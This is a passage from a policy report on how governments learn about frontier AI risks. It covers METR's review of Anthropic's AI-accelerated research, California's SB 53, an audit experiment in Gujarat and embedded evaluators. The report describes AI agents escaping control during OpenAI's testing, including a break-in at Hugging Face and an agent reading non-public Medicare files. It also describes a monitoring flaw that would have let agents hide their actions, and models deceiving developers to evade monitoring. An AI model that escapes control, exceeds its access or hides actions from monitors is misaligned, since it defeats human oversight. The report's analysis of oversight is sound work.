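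The company then began to publish more definite estimates of how much AI had sped up its research. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the newsletter thezvi. The card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7. The August statement of "less than 2" is consistent with both figures, but it would also have been true if the speed-up had been only 10%.

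### What METR saw

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic published its August assurance two days after METR began examining the basis for it. This made an outright lie riskier, although the company could redact what METR wrote.

By its own account, quoted by thezvi, METR had access to most of what an investigator would want. It saw test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, and records of how efficient training had become. It also saw headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of subjects agreed in advance, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that METR would have found relevant.

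Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR, collecting data, running analyses and commenting on its work. METR believed nobody else at the company knew more about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably prevented misunderstandings, but it also means that employees of the company under review assembled some of the evidence. METR formed its own conclusions, so its assessment is much closer to independent verification than a system card is, but it doesn't fully meet the definition.

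KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and credits for using them. METR (2026) announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It therefore had little need for Anthropic's money, but it still needed the company's permission to examine its research.

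In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR kept the right to describe how much access it had, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that this left the public more dependent on its judgement than was ideal. An official who has only the published version must therefore rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but cannot repeat the most important part of the analysis.

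### How the index measures speed

The main evidence left in the public version comes from an index of test scores. Anthropic adapted it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to compare models that have taken different tests. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that it relies on item response theory, a method also common in school examinations. In the simplest form of that theory,

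probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model solves a task half the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty, and 88% of the time if its ability is two units higher. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. Two models that never took the same test can then be placed on the same scale, as long as other models' results link their tests.

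Anthropic's version includes about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Analysts look for acceleration by plotting the scores against time and fitting two straight lines, one before a chosen date and one after it. The acceleration is the second slope divided by the first. If scores had risen by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year since, the acceleration would be 1.9.

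METR's estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as "between October 2023 and October 2025". METR also considered the redacted evidence and judged overall that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its team disagreed about some of this.

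The index covers tasks whose answers a program or another model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report that METR warned that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. But an index can also miss real advances. According to Rodriguez, METR observed that models' mathematics scores had not risen much faster than before, even though AI was by then solving famous open problems.

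The philosopher Toby Ord offered a different reading of the same scores. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run than earlier ones, and such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before, according to Rodriguez. This is a serious objection to the index result, because a straight line fitted through a jump shows an acceleration that may not continue. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. He may well be right, but outsiders can't check, so the public debate is about METR's weaker evidence.

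Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or might have trained its models less closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. METR had also repeated its analysis using other statistical methods, using other sets of tests and leaving out some models, and almost every version gave a figure of around two.

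### The models outsiders could not see

Anthropic's estimate of 1.7 in the Haiku card and METR's estimate of 1.9 were based on much the same index. METR said its figure was higher because it added new models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's names for them. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. All three were better than any model the public had seen.

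The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, but the unreleased models also weakened a rival explanation. With only public models, thezvi argues, one could claim that Anthropic's pace had jumped once, with Mythos, and was otherwise unchanged. That is harder to believe when the unreleased models' scores kept rising steeply after the jump.

A constant delay between training and release would hide an acceleration only temporarily. If Anthropic released every model four months after finishing it, the public scores would eventually show the same slope as the internal ones. But the delay matters a lot soon after the pace changes. If the change came in October 2025, an outsider who studied released models a year later would have eight months of evidence about the new pace instead of twelve. If a developer also holds its models back for longer as they become more dangerous,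 the public trend will look slower than the real one.

This affects any regulator that tries to check a company's forecasts by testing public models. The regulator may measure those models accurately and still misjudge how fast the company is progressing. Internal scores, with the date each model finished training, would help more than another test of a released model.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

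An acceleration could have causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Anthropic was using more computing power, but its use had also been growing before the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, and METR thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. But Rodriguez reports that they could not explain why it had lasted so long.

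METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this number, and the remaining evidence is suggestive at best. The acceleration seems to have begun around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people were finding promising ideas because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, though there were early signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

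In informal polls in October, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had answered quickly and because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster. Suppose AI makes half of a 100-day project 12 times faster but cannot shorten the other half, which is spent waiting for experiments. The project then takes about 54 days, so it moves only 1.8 times as fast.

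The 80% matters because the threshold depends only on the acceleration caused by AI. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it added 0.72, which alone would bring progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. On this calculation, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate before AI's share amounted to a doubling.

However, the policy compares today's pace with the pace before AI assistance, and researchers were already using AI by 2024 and 2025. If AI had made them 15% faster on average in those years, its total contribution would be 1.72 × 1.15, or almost exactly 2. Neither METR nor Anthropic has published a figure for that earlier help. Ajeya Cotra of METR read both the assessment and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Someone who assumed that AI hadn't sped up research in those earlier years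 could reasonably disagree.

### Was the August assurance wrong?

Later events made the statement partly out of date. Anthropic's August report covered February to July, and the company finished training Models 3 and 4 after that, so the report could not have included their scores. Anthropic had finished training Model 2 in July but may not have fully tested it in time for the report.

METR also published a review of the August report's section on automated research, after reading a private version of the report and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Because this judgement is about conditions at the time, new models cannot explain it. KSL's account doesn't suggest that METR accused Anthropic of lying.

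Some of the disagreement comes from measurement uncertainty. Even METR's later and better data gave an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which could not show whether the true figure was above or below 2. Treated as a rough probability distribution, that interval implies about a 40% chance that the figure was above 2. Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too, so they may sincerely have believed in August that the company was still below the threshold.

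The evidence best fits the view that Anthropic's belief was defensible but its report of that belief was too reassuring. Like Grossman's diamond seller, the company gave a bound that was consistent with a wide range of values, and did not say where in that range it thought the true value lay. It is less clear that Anthropic meant to mislead. A finding that it had crossed the threshold would have brought demanding security duties, but a company preparing to sell shares might also want to advertise rapid progress. Anthropic volunteered higher estimates within six weeks, before METR had published anything.

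A regulator could have avoided much of the difficulty by asking for the best estimate, the range around it and the models it covered, as well as whether the company had crossed its threshold. The regulator would also need to know how sure the company must be before it counts a threshold as crossed. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because the model might have crossed a threshold. If Anthropic had treated research speed the same way, METR's interval would have been enough to trigger action, even with a best estimate slightly below 2.

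According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who studies these risks, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its finding. Anthropic's August statement, although too reassuring, was also closer to METR's eventual estimate than some well-informed outsiders' expectations were.

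### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He did not dispute METR's estimate, but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

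McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is valid, because publishing those details could worsen the danger that METR was measuring. But it also suits Anthropic's commercial interest, and it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a government that can protect secrets. Thezvi suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

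He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its policy. Rodriguez reports that the company soon gave a short answer in a filing for its planned share sale, saying that it had crossed the threshold and citing both its current pace and what it expected from its next models. Anthropic had a legal reason to be accurate in the filing, as it did when it warned investors about incomplete monitoring.

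In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation, including limits on speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily. The filing made no specific commitment about the threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications, although its policy was meant to settle in advance what would happen at that point.

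## Laws that require developers to report: California's SB 53 and others

Anthropic gave its clearest answer about its research threshold in a filing for investors, whom the law forbids it to mislead. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, similarly forbids developers to make misleading statements about catastrophic risks from AI. It also requires them to publish some information and report other information to the state in confidence.

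### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A company can therefore come under the law as soon as it starts a large enough training run, but it does not have to tell anyone that the run has started.

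SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

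An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier draft that set a threshold of 100 people and required independent audits from 2030. The final law lowered the threshold but dropped the audit requirement.

### What the state learns, and when

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", the law's term for a frontier safety policy. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal deployment. The law sets no thresholds of its own and does not require outside assessors. The developer must describe its approach and then follow it. It can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could weaken its thresholds without breaking the law.

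A developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified model no later than the day it releases the model, and a system card can serve as the report. A large developer must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came three weeks after the model, so it would have been late under such a rule. But the duty applies only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, so officials may first read about a dangerous ability on the day that customers can use it.

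Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. This is the main safeguard for models that a company uses only internally. Developers send the summary every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after first warning about it, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived after the release. The state also doesn't receive the test results behind the summary.

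| Duty in SB 53 | Timing | Use for learning about a pending capability |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Review every year, publish changes within 30 days | Shows how the developer would look for one, but not what it has found |
| Publish a report on a new model | By the day of release | Little, because the model is already coming out |
| Send summaries of risk from internal deployment | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | The most direct, if the developer has assessed the model |
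| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only after something has gone wrong |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Always | Makes answers more reliable, but does not oblige the developer to volunteer anything |

### Incidents that nobody has to report

The law's deadlines for reporting incidents apply only to critical safety incidents, which it defines narrowly. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

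OpenAI's Medicare breach probably falls outside this definition. Nobody was hurt or killed, and the agent read a few non-public files, so OpenAI probably didn't miss a Californian deadline by waiting 29 days. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. If the agents deceived OpenAI's monitors and thereby raised the risk of a catastrophe, the state could argue that the break-in belongs to the fourth kind, because it happened during a test of hacking, not deception.

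The 15-day period also starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so this rule does not penalise a developer that discovers incidents weeks late because of poor monitoring.

### False statements and good faith

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban is not limited to published documents or released models, so it would also cover an executive who privately gave an official misleading assurances about a model still in training. Because the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, it could apply to a true but evasive answer, such as a denial that covers only released models.

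The law excuses a statement made in good faith if it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". An honestly mistaken developer therefore needs reasonable grounds for its statement, which gives it a reason to test its models properly before saying they are safe. The exception would probably have protected Anthropic's August estimate of its research speed, if the ban covered that estimate, since even METR's later range included values below the threshold.

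The law is weakest on assurances that become outdated, because it does not generally require developers to correct statements that were true when they made them. Under a similar rule, Boeing would have been in violation only if it had repeated its description of MCAS after the 2016 change, or perhaps if it had stayed silent in a way that misled officials.

### Employees who report

Employees may know that an assurance is false before anyone else does. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish certain employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. This protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee shows that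 reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who overhears that a test result was left out of a report, must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of the law, but not those who report dangers that break no law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

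SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, so the OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the German wiki would have had no protection under it. They could have gone to the attorney general, but it would be hard to argue that a wiki full of tips on cheating endangered more than 50 people.

### What a violation costs

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The ban on false statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

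If a developer would gain $100 million by concealing something and has a 20% chance of being caught, the deterrence condition requires a penalty above $500 million. The statutory maximum for one violation is $1 million, so the expected fine is $200,000. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, the fine would be only 1% of the gain.

The same concealment could count as several violations, because it could make an internal-deployment summary non-compliant, break the developer's framework and involve a false statement. Three violations a quarter for a year would cost the developer up to $12 million. The attorney general would have to prove at least 500 violations to reach $500 million, and the law does not explain how to count them.

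Lawsuits and lost reputation could cost much more. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) gives Anthropic's value at its share sale as about $1.5 trillion. At that value, a 0.034% fall in its share price would cost shareholders more than $500 million. Customers might also leave, and investors might sue. But these losses, like the fine, occur only if someone discovers the concealment. Volkswagen had far more than $500 million to lose and still cheated, because it did not expect to be caught.

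SB 53 does little to raise the chance that a dishonest company will be caught. It gives the Office of Emergency Services reports to review, but no power to test models or inspect records. The law affects such a company mainly indirectly, by protecting employees who report to the attorney general, who can then compare what they disclose with the company's written statement.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

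On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, using California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

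According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

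If the figures are right, the state's investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. Some of the incidents the public didn't learn about may have been trivial, or OpenAI may still have been checking them. Few of them are likely to meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Bonta's office had served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, and a company that must answer a direct legal question cannot choose which cases to mention. However, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

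OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had published detailed reports and would keep working with the attorney general's office.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus any profits from the alleged violations. Taking away profits helps deter violations because a company that is caught loses its gain. But if a company stood to gain $100 million from concealment and had a 20% chance of being caught, deterring it would still require a penalty of more than $400 million on top of the lost profits. At $2,500 per violation, one defendant would need to have committed more than 160,000 violations to face a penalty that large.

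### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union requires notice earlier than California does. Its AI Act has a "systemic risk" category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this threshold or of learning that it will. Because developers plan the computing power for a large training run in advance, they may have to give notice before training ends.

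Of these laws, this one comes closest to requiring developers to announce a pending capability. But developers do not have to predict a model's abilities in the notice, and computing power is only a rough guide to them. A developer could also reach the same ability with less computing power, although the Commission can place a model in the category on its own initiative.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the Commission misleading information.

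The maximum fine would exceed the $500 million needed in the example for a company with more than about $17 billion in annual turnover. The power to evaluate models also raises the chance of detection. However, the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and it is less clear how far it applies to a model used only inside an American company.

Ziosi notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. Its maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones are still very small compared with a gain of $100 million. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which California's final law does not, and these could improve detection.

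### "Trust but verify"

Before the legislature passed SB 53, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The reasoning, as Ziosi and her co-authors explain in their Carnegie report, is that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can build on.

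This is a good argument for starting with reports, but developers' reports are poor evidence of whether developers report honestly. The authors accept that California needs stronger independent evaluation and must make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Much will depend on how officials apply the law, including how much detail they expect in a framework and how they sort incident reports. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the question. One writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and one adviser is at OpenAI.

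A company can also satisfy a reporting law with a document written for that purpose. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi criticises Anthropic for writing a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law requires Anthropic to follow the compliance framework, but Anthropic might not break the law if it broke a stricter promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy. A regulator would have to compare the two documents and ask about every difference.

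### The proposals of November 2026

On 18 November Newsom published a four-expert panel's recommendations, which would fill several of these gaps. Under them, the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers could then no longer avoid outside testing by keeping a model internal.

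Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists further proposals. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and report more kinds of incidents. They would also disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give the state an early sign of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. It could also order an emergency shutdown if a developer refused to contain a dangerous system.

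None of this is law yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has drafted legislation and that he wants it passed before he leaves office. The legislature returns on 7 December. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Wiblin supports the plan, but he thinks AI could begin to do essentially all the work of building its successors as early as summer 2027, in which case audits that start in 2028 would come too late.

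Dario Amodei's five principles for federal legislation, published on 30 November, overlap with California's plan. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when it starts training the model, when it starts using it internally, and when it releases it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal deployment or release if the risk was unacceptable. Every frontier company would also give outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, continuing access similar to an employee's.

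Amodei's fourth principle would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. This would give officials time to examine the model before it sped up the company's research. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. Under the fifth principle, an agency would set capability thresholds that a company could not exceed without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei proposes no figures.

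### Objections

Critics disagree about whether Amodei wants too much regulation or too little. Hot Air, a conservative site hostile to him, argues that his proposed rules would give control of the industry to evaluators with close ties to Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who thinks a slowdown is not enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Hot Air's complaint is a reason to let the state choose the outside evaluators, as California is considering, but not a reason to do without them.

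Evaluators with broad access cost money and take up staff time, and companies worry about their secrets. Thezvi thinks this is why developers have not yet given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. California's panel would add to the cost by putting a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, to fund public computing. The surcharge would give companies a reason to buy less auditing unless the state also set how much each company needs.

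Confidentiality is easier to handle when developers report to a government than when they publish. SB 53 keeps incident reports and internal-deployment summaries out of public records, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the original text for five years. The law does not give the Office a routine right to read those originals. Such a right would let officials see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, without giving it to competitors.

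Federal opposition may be the biggest obstacle. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Wiblin considers a court challenge a bigger danger to California's plans than action by Congress, which he thinks lacks the votes to override state rules. Any federal bill, including the revised FRONTIER Act, will raise the question of whether to override state laws. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. If a federal law replaced SB 53 with weaker duties, officials could learn less about internal deployment than California is now entitled to know.

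## Who chooses and pays the checker: an audit experiment and AI companies' outside assessors

California's expert panel wants the state to consider assigning auditors to AI companies instead of letting the companies choose their own. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested a similar change on factories. Auditors reported pollution far more honestly when the factories neither chose nor paid them.

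### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm. The auditors visit in three seasons, measure the pollution in waste water and chimney gas, and send their report to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes written rules that look strict. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, cannot audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for a false report.

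But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. The economists randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. Each plant in the new system had to accept an auditor the economists picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for real measurements. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended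 on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To test the old system, the colleges also took measurements at some of the plants still in it, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but the repeat measurements put 59% of them above it. The auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit in 73% of cases, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements, apparently because auditors who made up readings chose ones that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

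Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit in the old system and about 5% in the new one. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. The new system therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits, a modest fall compared with the usual variation between readings. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most. They also had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

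### What carries over to AI

The economists introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat measurements do little if auditors still win business by being lenient, random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work, and a plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the results. A regulator that copied only the central pool could not count on the same improvement.

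The experiment also relied on a measurement that nobody seriously disputed. Two teams that sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, so a large, repeated gap shows that one of them is wrong. Disagreement over tests of the same AI model can be honest, because one team may be better at elicitation or have chosen harder tasks. Even the members of the METR team that estimated how fast Anthropic's research was going did not fully agree. Without a true figure to compare against, paying assessors for accuracy would reward them for agreeing with whoever checked them.

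A second team could check some answers about AI developers, much as it could re-measure a chimney's emissions. For example, it could check whether the developer ran every test it listed, whether the model it submitted is the one its staff use, or when a model finished training. The regulator could pay assessors for accuracy on questions like these and use expert judgement for the rest.

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, while only a few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models. If a regulator picked at random from four assessors, a developer would have a one in four chance of getting its favourite. Gujarat's regulator could also shut a polluting plant, whereas the US government's testing centre cannot block a model's release. More honest reports might therefore change developers' behaviour less than they changed that of factories.

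A company can also influence an assessor without paying it. METR takes no fee but still needs a company's permission, and a company that dislikes its findings could decline to invite it back. There is some evidence against this worry, since Anthropic gave METR much wider access in August 2026, three months after METR had publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports. But this is a single case, and outsiders cannot tell whether an assessor softened a report in the hope of working with the company again.

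### OpenAI's promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded assessors with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Ten days later OpenAI said that outside groups would assess its models during training as well as before release, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

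Access during training matters because some dangers arise before there is a finished model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, could gain work from this argument, but the timing of the break-in supports it.

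OpenAI had already tried a small version that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the computers they used never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

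Two outsiders found in three weeks what OpenAI's own staff missed, which is a good argument for access. But the public learned much less than the company did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it removed.

### The programme of November 2026

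On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Their tasks, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets them out, are quite different:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | One run at first; a broader review of monitoring depends on agreeing its scope |
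| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor training and correct faults | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

The assessors can see much that outsiders otherwise could not. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can examine relevant code and data, query intermediate versions of a model, and read the results of training runs, including the model's reasoning where it is available. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

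Their access to people is much narrower. OpenAI chooses which employees may discuss confidential matters with Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR, which produced the story, that none of the four can read OpenAI staff's Slack messages.

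These limits matter most when an employee knows something that managers want to keep quiet. OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the German wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it. An employee with similar information could not share it with Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI had already approved that person. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo may say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

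Apollo's right to publish is otherwise fairly strong. It will write two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the deal. METR and Redwood had no such freedom in the summer. OpenAI may still withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property.

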